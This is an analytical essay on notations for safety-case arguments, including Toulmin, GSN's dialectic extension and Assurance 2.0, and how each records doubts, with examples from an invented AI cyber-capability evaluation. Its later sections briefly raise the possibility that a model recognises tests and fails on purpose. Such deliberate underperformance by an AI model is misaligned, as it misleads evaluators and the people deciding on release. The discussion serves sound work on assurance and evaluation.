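Conklin and Begeman blamed "cognitive overhead". In a passage that Stumpf quotes, they describe how people who are still struggling with a problem must also split their thinking into separate thoughts, then classify, label and link each one. In gIBIS, users could not create a note without first choosing its type and linking it to another. Conklin and Begeman also reported that users often discussed and structured uncontroversial items more than the important, controversial ones. If the same happens in safety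 cases, a detailed diagram may contain very little about the doubts that matter most.

*Analysing the Usability of a Design Rationale Notation* (Buckingham Shum, 1995) reports two studies of designers using QOC. The first examined the demands of using the notation. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) lists four tasks that beginners had to handle at once: separating ideas that someone had expressed together, classifying each idea, naming it and linking it to the rest. The second 1995 study found that QOC's layout of competing options suited designers badly when they were developing a single complex option in depth. Safety case authors are usually in that position because they argue about one system.

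The best evidence on when people stop recording their reasons comes from design classes at the University of Colorado. The students used PHI, a variant of IBIS that links issues when settling one affects another. In 1985, Raymond McCall asked two classes of about 20 students each to record their reasons while designing a shopping centre. This worked well until they began to draw the buildings, when it became effectively impossible to get them to keep recording.

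To check whether his teaching or the project was to blame, McCall had two other students document a housing design class taught by a well-known architect. He did not tell them his hypothesis. They wrote 175 pages about a group of five students, but their record also stopped shortly after the drawing began.

McCall then recorded student designers as they thought aloud, and analysed in detail one student's ten weeks of work on a house. That student said he would not be able to think in PHI's form while designing. When he saw the recordings and the analysis, he was surprised but agreed that he had been doing so. The format therefore matched his reasoning, and his difficulty was in noticing that reasoning while he worked. The studies were small and mostly informal, but McCall invented PHI, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

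Fischer and colleagues responded with JANUS, a kitchen design program that displayed objections as people drew. If the distances between the stove, sink and refrigerator added up to more than 23 feet, a message appeared, and the user could click on it to read the arguments behind the rule. In an informal test with people ranging from novices to expert designers, all users said the messages reminded them of rules they had not been thinking about. But they often ignored messages that appeared while they were working. One user said she could attend to only one thing at a time, and preferred to finish part of the design before asking for criticism. Another disagreed with some of the arguments and wanted to add his own counterarguments, but JANUS did not let him.

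The notations in these studies had no rebuttal field, so the studies cannot show how often people leave one empty. They do show people leaving out whole subjects. Fischer and colleagues' students consistently wrote about requirements and philosophy and left out the issues that arose in drawing the building. *Formality Considered Harmful* describes a similar pattern across many kinds of interactive system and attributes it to users being unwilling or unable to make structure explicit.

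Buckingham Shum and colleagues think practice can overcome much of the burden. Their program Compendium, a successor to gIBIS, works best when a trained person maps a meeting's discussion on a shared screen, so that the participants benefit immediately and can correct the record. People had used it on more than 100 projects in ten years. But its developers acknowledge that much of the evidence is anecdotal, and that not everyone who takes the two-day training course later uses it at work.

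### From recording a choice to persuading a reviewer

Charles Haley and Bashar Nuseibeh, who co-wrote the Compendium paper, also worked with colleagues on security arguments, which are much closer to safety cases. A "satisfaction argument" is meant to show that a system meets a security requirement. Buckingham Shum and colleagues give the example of a system that must display personnel data only to human resources staff.

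The first argument fails because the analyst cannot show that the users are human resources staff. In Toulmin's format, the analyst could write "unless some users are not human resources staff" without changing the system. Here the analyst adds checks to the system on who users are and what they may see, and then writes a new argument.

The new argument still depends on parts of the system behaving as described. An analyst could investigate those parts indefinitely, so at some point the analyst decides to trust the description and records that decision in the argument as a "trust assumption". This shows a reviewer where the checking stopped and gives them something specific to challenge. However, the example's diagrams do not show how the analysts agreed on the assumptions, which a sceptical reviewer would want to know. The authors suggest mapping that discussion in Compendium as well.

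The other design rationale systems addressed an easier problem. A designer compares options, and the best available window can be the right choice even if the case for it is weak. SIBYL's overall evaluation rated how plausible it was that an alternative was the best one. A safety case has to show that a system is safe *enough*, and being safer than the alternatives does not establish that. An undercutting defeater that only lowers one option's score in a design decision could leave a safety claim with no support.

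Safety case authors also have more incentive to record their reasoning, because they need the argument to get approval. Designers often record their reasons for someone else's benefit, perhaps years later, so they have less reason to continue. Fischer and colleagues describe a physician whose product, like a safety case, was the argument itself. Over 11 weeks in 1984, he used PHI software to write the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages about health care policy. Safety case authors are therefore probably less likely to give up than the design studies suggest.

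But an author who needs approval also has a reason to leave exceptions out, since each one may delay the release. The studies of students and designers did not test that pressure, so they cannot show whether authors would still record exceptions in a rebuttal field under it.

People find it hard to criticise work while doing it, and this problem is more likely to carry over to safety cases because it does not depend on who benefits from the record. The JANUS user who wanted to finish part of her kitchen design before considering criticism was asking for something like the pauses in Hawkins's method. Authors who must fill in a form as they write do not get such pauses.

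## The case for goal structures that carry challenges

People who find it hard to criticise an argument while writing it could write it first and criticise it later, which Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) now allows. The author draws the safety argument without filling in any "unless" box, and then the author or a reviewer attaches objections to the parts they doubt. Version 3 of the standard introduced the symbols for these objections in a dialectic extension to the core notation.

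### The core notation

GSN originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Toulmin's work heavily influenced it. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The group belongs to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation for people who work in system safety. There are six core elements, which the working group illustrates mainly with a fictional industrial press:

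- **Goal** (a rectangle): a claim, such as "the press is acceptably safe to operate" in a particular plant.
- **Strategy** (a parallelogram): a description of how smaller goals support a larger one, such as by addressing every identified hazard.
- **Solution** (a circle): a reference to evidence, such as an inspection report.
- **Context**: information that fixes the meaning or scope of a goal or strategy, such as the list of hazards.
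- **Assumption** (an oval marked A): a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "all credible hazards have been identified".
- **Justification** (an oval marked J): a reason for using a goal or strategy, such as an industry standard that permits the approach.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of a goal structure. A SupportedBy arrow runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and an InContextOf arrow runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions or justifications. In the press example, the top goal leads to a strategy, which leads to one goal for each hazard. One of these goals is that the press sufficiently mitigates the hazard of trapping an operator's hands in the drive machinery. Goals about a safety cage around the belts and the adequacy of the design are below it, and the inspection report is at the bottom. The arrows must not form a loop, because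 a goal would then support itself.

### Where Toulmin's parts went

Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra (2004), in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, compared Toulmin's model with GSN and with Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a second diagram notation for safety cases from their consultancy, Adelard. They write that claims in CAE are Toulmin's claims, evidence is his grounds, and an argument combines his warrant and backing. They treat GSN more briefly, equating goals with claims and relating strategies, smaller goals and solutions to warrants and grounds. Their account of Toulmin leaves out the qualifier and the rebuttal.

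The table fills in the rest from the 2021 standard.

| Toulmin's part | CAE, as described in 2004 | Core GSN | Extensions in GSN version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal | Nothing new |
| Grounds | Evidence | Solution or supporting goal | Nothing new |
| Warrant | Argument | Strategy, roughly | Nothing new |
| Backing | Argument | Justification of a strategy | Confidence argument |
| Qualifier | None | None | None |
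| Rebuttal | None | None, though an assumption can deny an exception | Challenge to a link or strategy |

A strategy in Goal Structuring Notation is only roughly equivalent to Toulmin's warrant. "Argument over all hazards" names a method, so it is neither true nor false. The corresponding warrant would be a rule that someone could dispute, such as "a machine is generally safe if its makers have dealt with every identified hazard". Authors may also leave the strategy out.

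To explain what a strategy does, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares it to a note between two lines of algebra:

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

(Divide both sides by y)

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The note explains the step, but the example does not mention that the step works only if y is not zero. If y is zero, the first line is true for every x, while the second is true only when x is 3.4. A strategy can likewise explain how an inference works without giving the conditions in which it fails.

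An author using core GSN could add "y is not zero" as an assumption. In an AI case, the assumption might be that the testers gave the model every tool a real attacker would have. Reed and Rowe did much the same when they turned Toulmin's exceptions into unstated premises. But a GSN assumption is unsupported by definition, so an author who records an important exception as an assumption does not have to show that anyone checked it.

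Some older GSN diagrams use a "problem" symbol for counter-evidence, such as failures in service that contradict a prediction. The working group now discourages this symbol and suggests the dialectic extension instead. Authors could attach a problem only to a goal, so they could not show that a doubt was about an inference.

Core GSN also has no place for a qualifier such as "presumably", and its SupportedBy arrows look the same whether the support is conclusive or only probable. Each arrow represents the claim that the supporting goals, if true, are *sufficient* to establish the goal above them. Yet the working group also writes that assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain.

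### Assurance claim points

Version 3 also introduced the assurance claim point, a small black square that an author places on a link. Its label leads to a separate "confidence argument" for trusting that link. The square can also go on a solution or context element, where the confidence argument is about whether the document that the element refers to can be trusted. Assurance claim points keep the reasons for thinking the system safe separate from the reasons for trusting the argument.

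According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a confidence argument should generally give reasons to believe the step, identify the remaining uncertainties, and show that they are small enough to accept. In the group's insulin pump example, the safety argument relies on design documents, which would no longer describe the pump if a patient had altered it. In the confidence argument, the group lists this possibility and answers that nobody has reported patients tampering with their pumps, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect an alteration.

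In Toulmin's format, the author could write "unless the patient has altered the pump". The confidence argument contains the same exception and the reasons for thinking it does not matter, so it provides much of the record that the rebuttal field lacks.

A confidence argument can also provide backing. To support the inference that the pump is safe because its hazards have been dealt with, the working group suggests pointing out that safety engineers widely accept arguing for safety one hazard at a time, which is a reason to trust a general rule. But a claim point is attached to a link rather than a rule. If ten links depend on the same bad rule, a reviewer who finds the fault at one link has no symbol to follow to the other nine. The working group does recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share an uncertainty, but someone has to do this by reading them.

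Claim points are a poor substitute for qualifiers because they don't show the reader whether a claim is almost certain or merely likely. A confidence argument concludes that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, but the wording of the claim in the main diagram does not change. The working group says that strong evidence in one part of a safety case may compensate for low confidence in another, but leaves the author to argue this each time.

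Authors do not have to put a claim point on every link. The working group advises them to choose the links that matter most or are hardest to justify. A link without one may therefore be a link the author thought obvious or a link nobody examined.

### How a challenge works

The dialectic extension adds a dashed arrow called Challenges. It can start from a goal or a solution and point at any element or link in the diagram, including another Challenges arrow. A challenger uses a solution to cite counter-evidence and a goal to make a counterclaim, which needs its own argument and evidence before the challenge is complete. If a challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over its target to mark it as defeated.

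In the invented AI evaluation, a solution containing the test results supports the goal "the model cannot break into real networks of this type". A reviewer could add a counterclaim that the testers withheld tools a real attacker would supply, support it with the list of tools from the test, and point the dashed arrow at the SupportedBy link. If the challenge succeeds, the cross goes on the link to record an undercutting defeater, and the goal and the solution stay unmarked.

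| Kind of defeater | Example | Target of the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A scoring error counted successful break-ins as failures | The solution |
| Undercutting | The testers withheld tools that a real attacker would supply | The SupportedBy link |
| Rebutting | Somebody has already used the model to break into such a network | The goal |

This is more flexible than Toulmin Argumentation Logic, which does not allow attacks on the evidence or exceptions that the developer never listed. The developer can also challenge the dashed arrow, replying that the withheld tools would have made no difference. The reviewer's fact is still accepted, but it no longer counts against the inference.

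The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge sound evidence when the fault is in the inference drawn from it. This makes the effect on the rest of the argument unclear, partly because several goals can cite the same solution. Suppose the results also support a second goal, that the model fails when it has only basic tools. If the reviewer crosses out the results because the testers withheld better tools, the second goal loses its evidence too, even though the objection does not affect it. Crossing out the link between the results and the first goal would remove only the faulty inference.

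The working group's terms make this mistake easier. In its chapter on reviewing arguments, "undercutting" has roughly Pollock's meaning. For example, someone might infer that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. The fact that the car is on a private road undercuts that inference without disputing the speed. In the chapter on dialectics, however, a challenge "rebuts" if it comes from a goal and "undercuts" if it comes from a solution, whatever its target. Evidence against a claim therefore "undercuts" the claim, and an argument against a strategy "rebuts" the strategy, which is the reverse of Pollock's usage. The working group acknowledges that the two chapters disagree and says that the next version will resolve it. Until then, the arrow's target shows what kind of challenge is being made more reliably than the label does.

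### When several goals support one

Pointing at a SupportedBy link works when a goal has only one support. When several goals jointly support another, GSN treats their arrows as parts of a single inference, which nobody can challenge piece by piece. A dashed arrow can't point at all of them at once either. The author has to change the diagram first:

1. The original diagram shows goal G1 supported directly by goals G2 and G3.
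2. The author inserts a strategy, S1, between G1 and the other two, describing how they are meant to support it.
3. The challenge points at S1.
4. If the challenge succeeds, the author crosses out S1 and leaves the three goals alone.

The extra work is useful because it makes somebody describe reasoning that the original diagram left implicit. But an objecting reviewer may have to write the strategy for the developer, who can then reply that this was never the argument. The working group acknowledges that people often want to challenge an argument as written, but allows this only where a goal has a single support or the author has already drawn a strategy.

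Test results add a further complication because GSN's rules let a strategy lead to goals but not directly to solutions. Suppose a developer draws five sets of test results beneath the claim that a model cannot break into real networks. A reviewer accepts all five but doubts that they are enough together. Inserting a strategy directly above the results would break the rules, so somebody must first give each set its own goal, stating what it shows, and then put the strategy above those goals. The working group already recommends these intermediate goals because they make each item's contribution clearer. Because AI cases depend heavily on combining tests, a developer who skips these goals leaves the reviewer with a lot of redrawing.

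### How far a defeat spreads

Once a link or goal is marked with a cross, someone has to decide what happens to the claims above it. Bex and Prakken's logic determines this by a fixed procedure. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves it to expert judgement, accepts that the outcome may vary, and suggests recording the reasons in the text accompanying the diagram.

Its examples show how much this leaves to the experts' judgment. In one, a successful challenge defeats the strategy connecting a goal to everything that supports it. The experts consider the goal true anyway, so it stays unmarked, although the author must deal with the missing support before the final version. In another, a challenge defeats one of the three goals supporting a larger goal. The experts decide the larger goal is still valid but has weaker support.

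A good reason not to automate these decisions is that a program that looked only at the diagram could not tell whether a goal needs all the goals beneath it. If a press has three serious hazards and its makers have dealt with only two, the press is unsafe. But if a claim rests on an analysis of the product, an audit of the process and a record of use in the field, it may still have enough support without one of them. Both arguments can be drawn as three goals beneath one, with the same arrows.

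The example with no remaining support is harder to defend. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so a claim with no support should not look the same as a supported one. In Verheij's system, the unsupported claim would be "unevaluated" if nothing else bore on it. GSN's nearest symbol is a hollow diamond, which marks a goal that the author has intentionally not developed yet. The goal in the other example, which has lost some of its support, has no mark either, because GSN has no qualifier. A developer who needs approval has a reason to judge that a defeat does not spread far, and the diagram does little to reveal that judgment.

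Authors can also forget to update the crosses. In *gsn2x*, a program that turns text files into GSN diagrams, users mark a defeated element by typing "defeated: true". The program's documentation, *Dialectic Extension*, reproduces an example from the GSN standard in which replies defeat the challenges to two goals and a solution. All three should then lose their crosses, but only the solution does, because the text file still marks both goals as defeated. This error makes an argument look worse than it is. The opposite error, in which a goal still looks sound after losing its support, would be more dangerous.

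### Review and bias

Supporters of GSN can reply that notation alone does not make an argument good. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes in version 3, emphasises that a good argument also needs a process of review and challenge. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, criticised bias in safety cases, and the slides connect the dialectic extension to his criticism.

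Guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes how such bias arises without any intention to mislead. Authors concentrate on the top claim, look for evidence consistent with it, and disregard evidence that is not. The group therefore recommends that they challenge the argument while writing it, and suggests that a second person may help. To decide when to stop, a team can apply a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument, but completing the list is a sufficient search only if the list itself is complete.

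This is a reasonable defence of GSN as a way to *record* challenges. Even on this account, finding them depends on the process. A link with no dashed arrow looks the same whether a reviewer spent a week looking for faults or nobody checked.

Even a challenge that has been recorded and answered needs careful reading, because the answer may address only part of it. In an example from the guidance, the claim is that a team has identified all threats to a system through a structured brainstorm. Someone finds a threat missing from the team's list. The reply is that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates, and the diagram marks the challenge as defeated. But the missing threat was also evidence that the brainstorm can miss things, and the reply does not address that.

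A reader can notice this only if the challenge and the reply are kept. The working group sees value in keeping them, but lets authors hide them or move them into a side-argument to keep the final diagram clear. A developer who does this should tell reviewers where to find them.

As evidence that challenges help, the guidance cites a study of two randomly chosen accidents involving new technology. The study found that systematic challenge could have revealed at least some of the weaknesses in advance, including single points of failure and poor operating procedures. This evidence is weak because people can more easily think of the right objection when they already know how an accident happened. The study also concerned the practice of challenging arguments, so it could not show that drawing the challenges in GSN adds anything.

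### Tools and use since 2021

Version 3 is still the latest version on the Safety Critical Systems Club's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard* page. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable model of the notation last modified in January 2026, also builds on version 3. The working group has therefore not published the correction it promised for "undercutting".

Software for drawing challenges exists. *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* announces full support for claim points and the dialectic extension in ASCE, Adelard's program for drawing safety cases. ASCE also lets users add defeaters to CAE diagrams, as part of its support for Assurance 2.0, a method that requires authors to resolve every defeater. Users can hide the defeaters they have addressed, which avoids some of the clutter while keeping the record.

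There is much less evidence that engineers use these features. In 2021, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group said that dialectic argument in safety cases was relatively immature and had few public examples from real projects. *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development*, a 2026 paper about cars, still describes traditional safety cases as focusing mainly on positive assertions.

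## The case for investigating every defeater until it is refuted

In Toulmin's layout, a finished argument can contain an "unless" clause. Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, think a finished safety case should not. In their method, Assurance 2.0, anyone can raise doubts while the case is being written, but the developers must deal with all of them before anyone relies on the case.

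Advocates of investigating every defeater want the case to be "indefeasible", a term that Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes from the philosophy of knowledge. A belief is indefeasible if no new information would make its holder abandon it. Rushby uses Bertrand Russell's example of Alice, who looks at a clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she does not seem to know the time, because learning that the clock had stopped would take her reason away. Nobody can be sure that no such information exists, so Rushby settles for being unable to imagine any. Even this is stricter than Hitchcock's rule, which lets a reasoner leave some exceptions unchecked.

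### Steps as good as deductive

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them wherever possible.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call this approach natural language deductivism. It treats an argument in ordinary language as an attempted proof, except that the premises need only be plausible, so the conclusion is only plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term as a criticism, because she thought the standard fitted everyday arguments badly. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride", since they are not writing about everyday arguments.

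The uncertainty then has to lie in the evidence. A test report cannot logically prove a claim about a system, so somebody must judge whether it is strong enough. Assurance 2.0 splits this judgement into two steps. The author first states what the testers measured, then argues for a useful claim that follows from it. If the evidence is strong enough, the author treats the useful claim as settled and uses it like a premise in a proof.

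The author judges the strength of evidence by asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. For example, "the system passed N tests" is weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually if nobody counted its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace the statement with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

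### How a sideclaim replaces an exception

A sideclaim states the condition under which a reasoning step holds. Bloomfield and Rushby write the relationship like this, where ⊃ means "implies" and ∧ means "and":

sideclaim ⊃ (subclaims ⊃ parent claim)

This is logically equivalent to:

(sideclaim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim

The sideclaim is therefore one more premise, which the author draws to one side to show its purpose. Harry's sideclaim would be that at least one of his parents was not an alien and that he has not become a naturalised American. If those are the only exceptions to the rule about Bermuda, the step is deductive and no longer needs the word "presumably". Holloway's example about Sam's eligibility to be President also turns exceptions into premises.

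The author now has to support the sideclaim. This is difficult when a step argues, as many do, that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with each hazard. The sideclaim is then that they have identified *all* the hazards, which nobody can prove. Rushby proposes citing evidence about the search for hazards, such as the method used, how carefully the team applied it and how well it has worked before. He insists that this "is not a trick", because a reviewer can assess that evidence, whereas an inductive step lets the author leave a gap without justifying its size.

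An author who suspects a gap but cannot identify it can add the sideclaim "something missing here". No evidence supports this sideclaim, so the step remains visibly unfinished.

### What happens to a doubt

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how a doubt moves through a case:

1. **Someone raises it.** A developer or reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the argument. It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The claim it affects immediately counts as unsupported.
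2. **Someone sharpens it.** The doubt becomes a defeater with a specific claim, such as "the testers withheld tools that a real attacker would supply". The investigator builds an argument beneath it.
3. **Someone resolves it.** If the investigator refutes the defeater, the original claim recovers. If the investigator sustains it, the developers have to repair the argument or the system. They can also accept the defeater as a residual risk, with a written justification that its likelihood and impact are small enough.

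If the defeater about withheld tools is sustained, the developer could repeat the tests with those tools or narrow the claim to attackers who lack them. The defeater can then stay in the file as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the developer answered it.

A finished case can still contain an "unless", because a developer may accept a doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system built to withstand two faults, which might encounter three. The software that evaluates the argument marks a residual risk "false", as if somebody had refuted it, so the top claim can come out as true while a known doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they ignore residual doubts when judging whether an argument is sound, and defend this by arguing that the risk is insignificant. A decision-maker should therefore read the list of residual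 risks as well as the verdict. Frontier AI cases consider catastrophic harms, so a developer could reasonably accept a doubt this way only if it were very unlikely to be true.

### True, false and unsupported

Every claim in Assurance 2.0 has the value true, false or unsupported, much like Verheij's values of justified, defeated and unevaluated. Fixed rules carry the Assurance 2.0 values up from the bottom of the argument.

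| Part of the argument | Effect |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | It is unsupported, unless the author has justified it as an assumption, which counts as true |
| Evidence | The useful claim is true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and otherwise unsupported |
| Ordinary reasoning step | The parent claim is true if every subclaim and sideclaim is true, and otherwise unsupported |
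| Exploratory defeater | If it is false, it has no effect; if it is true or unsupported, the claim it affects is unsupported |
| Exact defeater | The target takes the opposite value, or is unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

An exploratory defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim, so if the defeater is true, the claim loses support but may still be true. An exact defeater is the direct negation of the claim, which must therefore be false if the defeater is true.

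A false subclaim also leaves its parent claim unsupported, but not necessarily false. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot break into a network because it cannot find security flaws. If the model can in fact find them, the argument fails, but the model might still be unable to break in for some other reason. Concluding that it can break in would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

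Bloomfield and colleagues also write the rule for ordinary reasoning steps as a line of a logic program:

`parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater`

The symbol ":-" means "holds if", and the commas mean "and". The minus sign is a strict "not", so the program must prove the defeater false before it can conclude the parent claim. If an exception hasn't been investigated, the claim loses its support in Assurance 2.0, whereas it stands under the weaker "~R" of Toulmin Argumentation Logic. The Assurance 2.0 rule also avoids a problem with GSN's dialectic extension, in which a goal can lose all its support and stay unmarked.

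However, the program includes "-defeater" only where someone has raised a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues' software treats arguments and evidence as sound until somebody objects. An exception that nobody has thought of therefore has no effect in either system.

### Two levels of doubt about a light

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of defeater with an electrician who has installed a light:

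1. The claim "the light is OK" rests on three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A sideclaim adds that nothing else needs checking. All four have support, so the top claim is true.
2. Someone attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim, objecting that the three checks are insufficient because a part might work now and fail soon. Showing this for the bulb, the switch or the wiring would be enough to sustain the defeater.
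3. Someone else attaches an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", to the claim that the bulb will soon wear out. Evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so the exact defeater is true and the claim about wearing out is false.
4. Nobody has investigated whether the switch or the wiring will fail soon, so those claims are unsupported. The exploratory defeater is therefore unsupported too, and so are the sideclaim and the claim that the light is OK.

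The investigation showed that the original claim was too vague. The electrician should say how long the light has to last, and give separate arguments that it works today and that it will keep working.

Even if the electrician also refuted the worries about the switch and the wiring, the exploratory defeater would not be refuted. When any one subclaim would be enough to establish a parent claim, Bloomfield and colleagues' rule makes the parent true if at least one subclaim is true and unsupported otherwise, but never false. To refute the exploratory defeater, the electrician would need another exact defeater, perhaps "no part will fail soon", with its own argument and a sideclaim that no other part matters. There is good reason for this caution, since ruling out three kinds of failure does not rule out a fourth, but it makes refuting a defeater more laborious than it first appears.

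### Rushby's objections to Toulmin

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls Toulmin's influence on safety cases "unfortunate". Logic lets a reviewer check an argument's reasoning separately from its subject matter. If A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B are about. In Rushby's view, Toulmin gave up this separation to handle subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may disagree on the premises. Engineers can express their doubts about the world without a different kind of logic.

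This is a fair complaint about Toulmin's 1958 diagram, which had no rules for working out which conclusions still hold. It doesn't apply to Toulmin Argumentation Logic, whose rules give the same result whatever the warrants are about. Toulmin's best-known example is also about nationality law, where people can agree on the statute and still need to deal with exceptions.

Rushby has a more interesting argument against inductive steps in general. He writes such a step as follows:

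p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

If an inductive step is any good, some missing condition, *a*, would make it deductive. An author who knows what *a* is should add it to the argument, and one who doesn't know cannot tell how large the gap is. Rushby concludes that there is no good reason to leave the step inductive in either case.

But an author can know the missing condition without being able to establish it. A developer may know that the testers withheld some tools, but not whether those tools would have made a difference. Adding "the tools would have made no difference" as a subclaim would make the step deductive, but the subclaim would have no support. Toulmin's "unless" records the same gap and lets the author keep a tentative conclusion. Rushby's argument is therefore strong against a bare "presumably" but much weaker when the exception is named. He also accepts that a case with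 inductive steps should use qualifiers to mark them.

His practical argument is more convincing. A reviewer of a deductive argument can take one step at a time and ask whether the subclaims guarantee the claim. With an inductive step, nobody knows how much support is enough, so authors are tempted to add more material "just in case". Rushby also thinks that reviewers challenge an argument more effectively when its author claims to have listed every condition that matters. That is plausible, but he cites no experiment that compares the two approaches. He does cite a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three published assurance cases they examined. None of those cases was framed deductively, so the study cannot show that a deductive framing would have prevented the mistakes.

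Rushby rejects defeasible logic for a different reason. A robot whose cameras disagree, or an emergency doctor waiting for test results, has to act on incomplete and conflicting information, and so needs to draw a reasonable conclusion now and revise it later. He argues that the developers of a safety case should resolve the conflict instead. This is right for a finished case, because a regulator can refuse approval if a conflict is unresolved. It is less persuasive for a draft, and Rushby's 2020 paper recommends starting with inductive steps and recording challenges and replies. His disagreement with Toulmin is therefore mostly about what may remain in the finished case.

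### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method that starts from doubts. In *Eliminative Induction*, they observe that there is no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case justifies. They build on Francis Bacon's 1620 idea that one can support a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so eliminating doubts increases confidence.

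In the notation, which Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, summarise, each kind of defeater has its own place. An argument about the electrician's light might include these:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The light works, *unless* the bulb is dead |
| Undermining | Evidence | A test record shows that the bulb lit, *but* the record is for another bulb |
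| Undercutting | An inference rule | If the bulb, switch and wiring are sound, the light works, *unless* the power is off |

The author eliminates each defeater with further argument or evidence, which may attract defeaters of its own. To stop this from continuing forever, the notation has two terminators. "Assumed OK" marks a defeater that the author considers too obviously false to need more evidence. "Is OK" marks an inference rule that cannot fail because its premise and conclusion amount to the same thing. An author can abuse "Assumed OK" in the same way as an assumption in GSN, but the label shows reviewers exactly where the author stopped checking.

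The method applies even when a safety case relies on a mathematical proof about the system. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument* (2015) uses it to look for doubts about the claims, evidence and inferences in such a case.

Eliminative argumentation may also change how engineers think. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, added the method to GSN. Its engineers argue that the system is *unsafe*, so their tendency to look for evidence that confirms their position leads them towards faults. The company is describing its own practice, with no comparison group, so this is weak evidence that the method finds more faults.

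An author can use the same approach in Assurance 2.0 by attaching the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and trying to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer a positive argument that the system is safe. They also warn against measuring confidence by the number of resolved defeaters, because an author could raise the total by adding trivial variations. They would instead judge how thoroughly the author searched for defeaters, as engineers do with hazard analysis.

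### Why learned systems rarely fit

In 2015, Rushby called his demand for deductive reasoning "a radical proposal" and wrote that it remained to be seen whether it was feasible. The demand is much harder to meet for learned systems. His later paper gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds. If its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and the mechanism that connects them adds little enough delay, the claim follows. A language model has no comparable parts with known limits that together prove it cannot break into a company network.

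Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that finding reasons to trust a system after it has been built may be infeasible for AI and machine learning. Rushby proposes gathering some of the evidence while the system is running instead of beforehand. That could reveal a failure early, but it would not make the inference behind the release decision deductive.

A defender of Assurance 2.0 could reply that the method is working correctly, because developers who cannot show that a claim follows from the evidence have not established it, and should change the system or claim less. This is reasonable when the alternative is to overstate what the tests show. But the developers might then be left with a claim such as "the model failed these forty tasks with these tools", which follows from the evidence but is too narrow to support a release decision. For any broader claim, the verdict would be "unsupported"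 whether they had run one weak test or spent a year testing, and the person deciding on release needs to know which.

Alternatively, the author can add a sideclaim that covers the gap. Any argument becomes deductive if the author adds "if these subclaims are true, the main claim is true". A sideclaim such as "the tests are representative" nearly does this. It might cover the possibilities that the testers chose too few tasks, that they withheld important tools, and that the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. An "unless" field would at least have prompted the author to list these separately.

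Rushby distinguishes two kinds of defeat. "Graduated" defeat means that there is too little evidence, such as too few test tasks, and more testing can reduce it. "Noetic" defeat means that something is wrong or missing that takes away the evidence's value, such as a faulty scoring method or a model that fails on purpose. Running a thousand more tests that such a model recognises would not help. Combining the two kinds is dangerous because a developer could cite the large number of tests as evidence that they are representative and never address the possibility of deliberate failure.

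Assurance 2.0 requires evidence for the sideclaim, and a reviewer can attach each of these doubts to it. A careful author would write a separate sideclaim for each doubt and keep the refuted defeaters visible. But if someone uses the software to hide those defeaters, a reader will see only the claim that the tests are representative.

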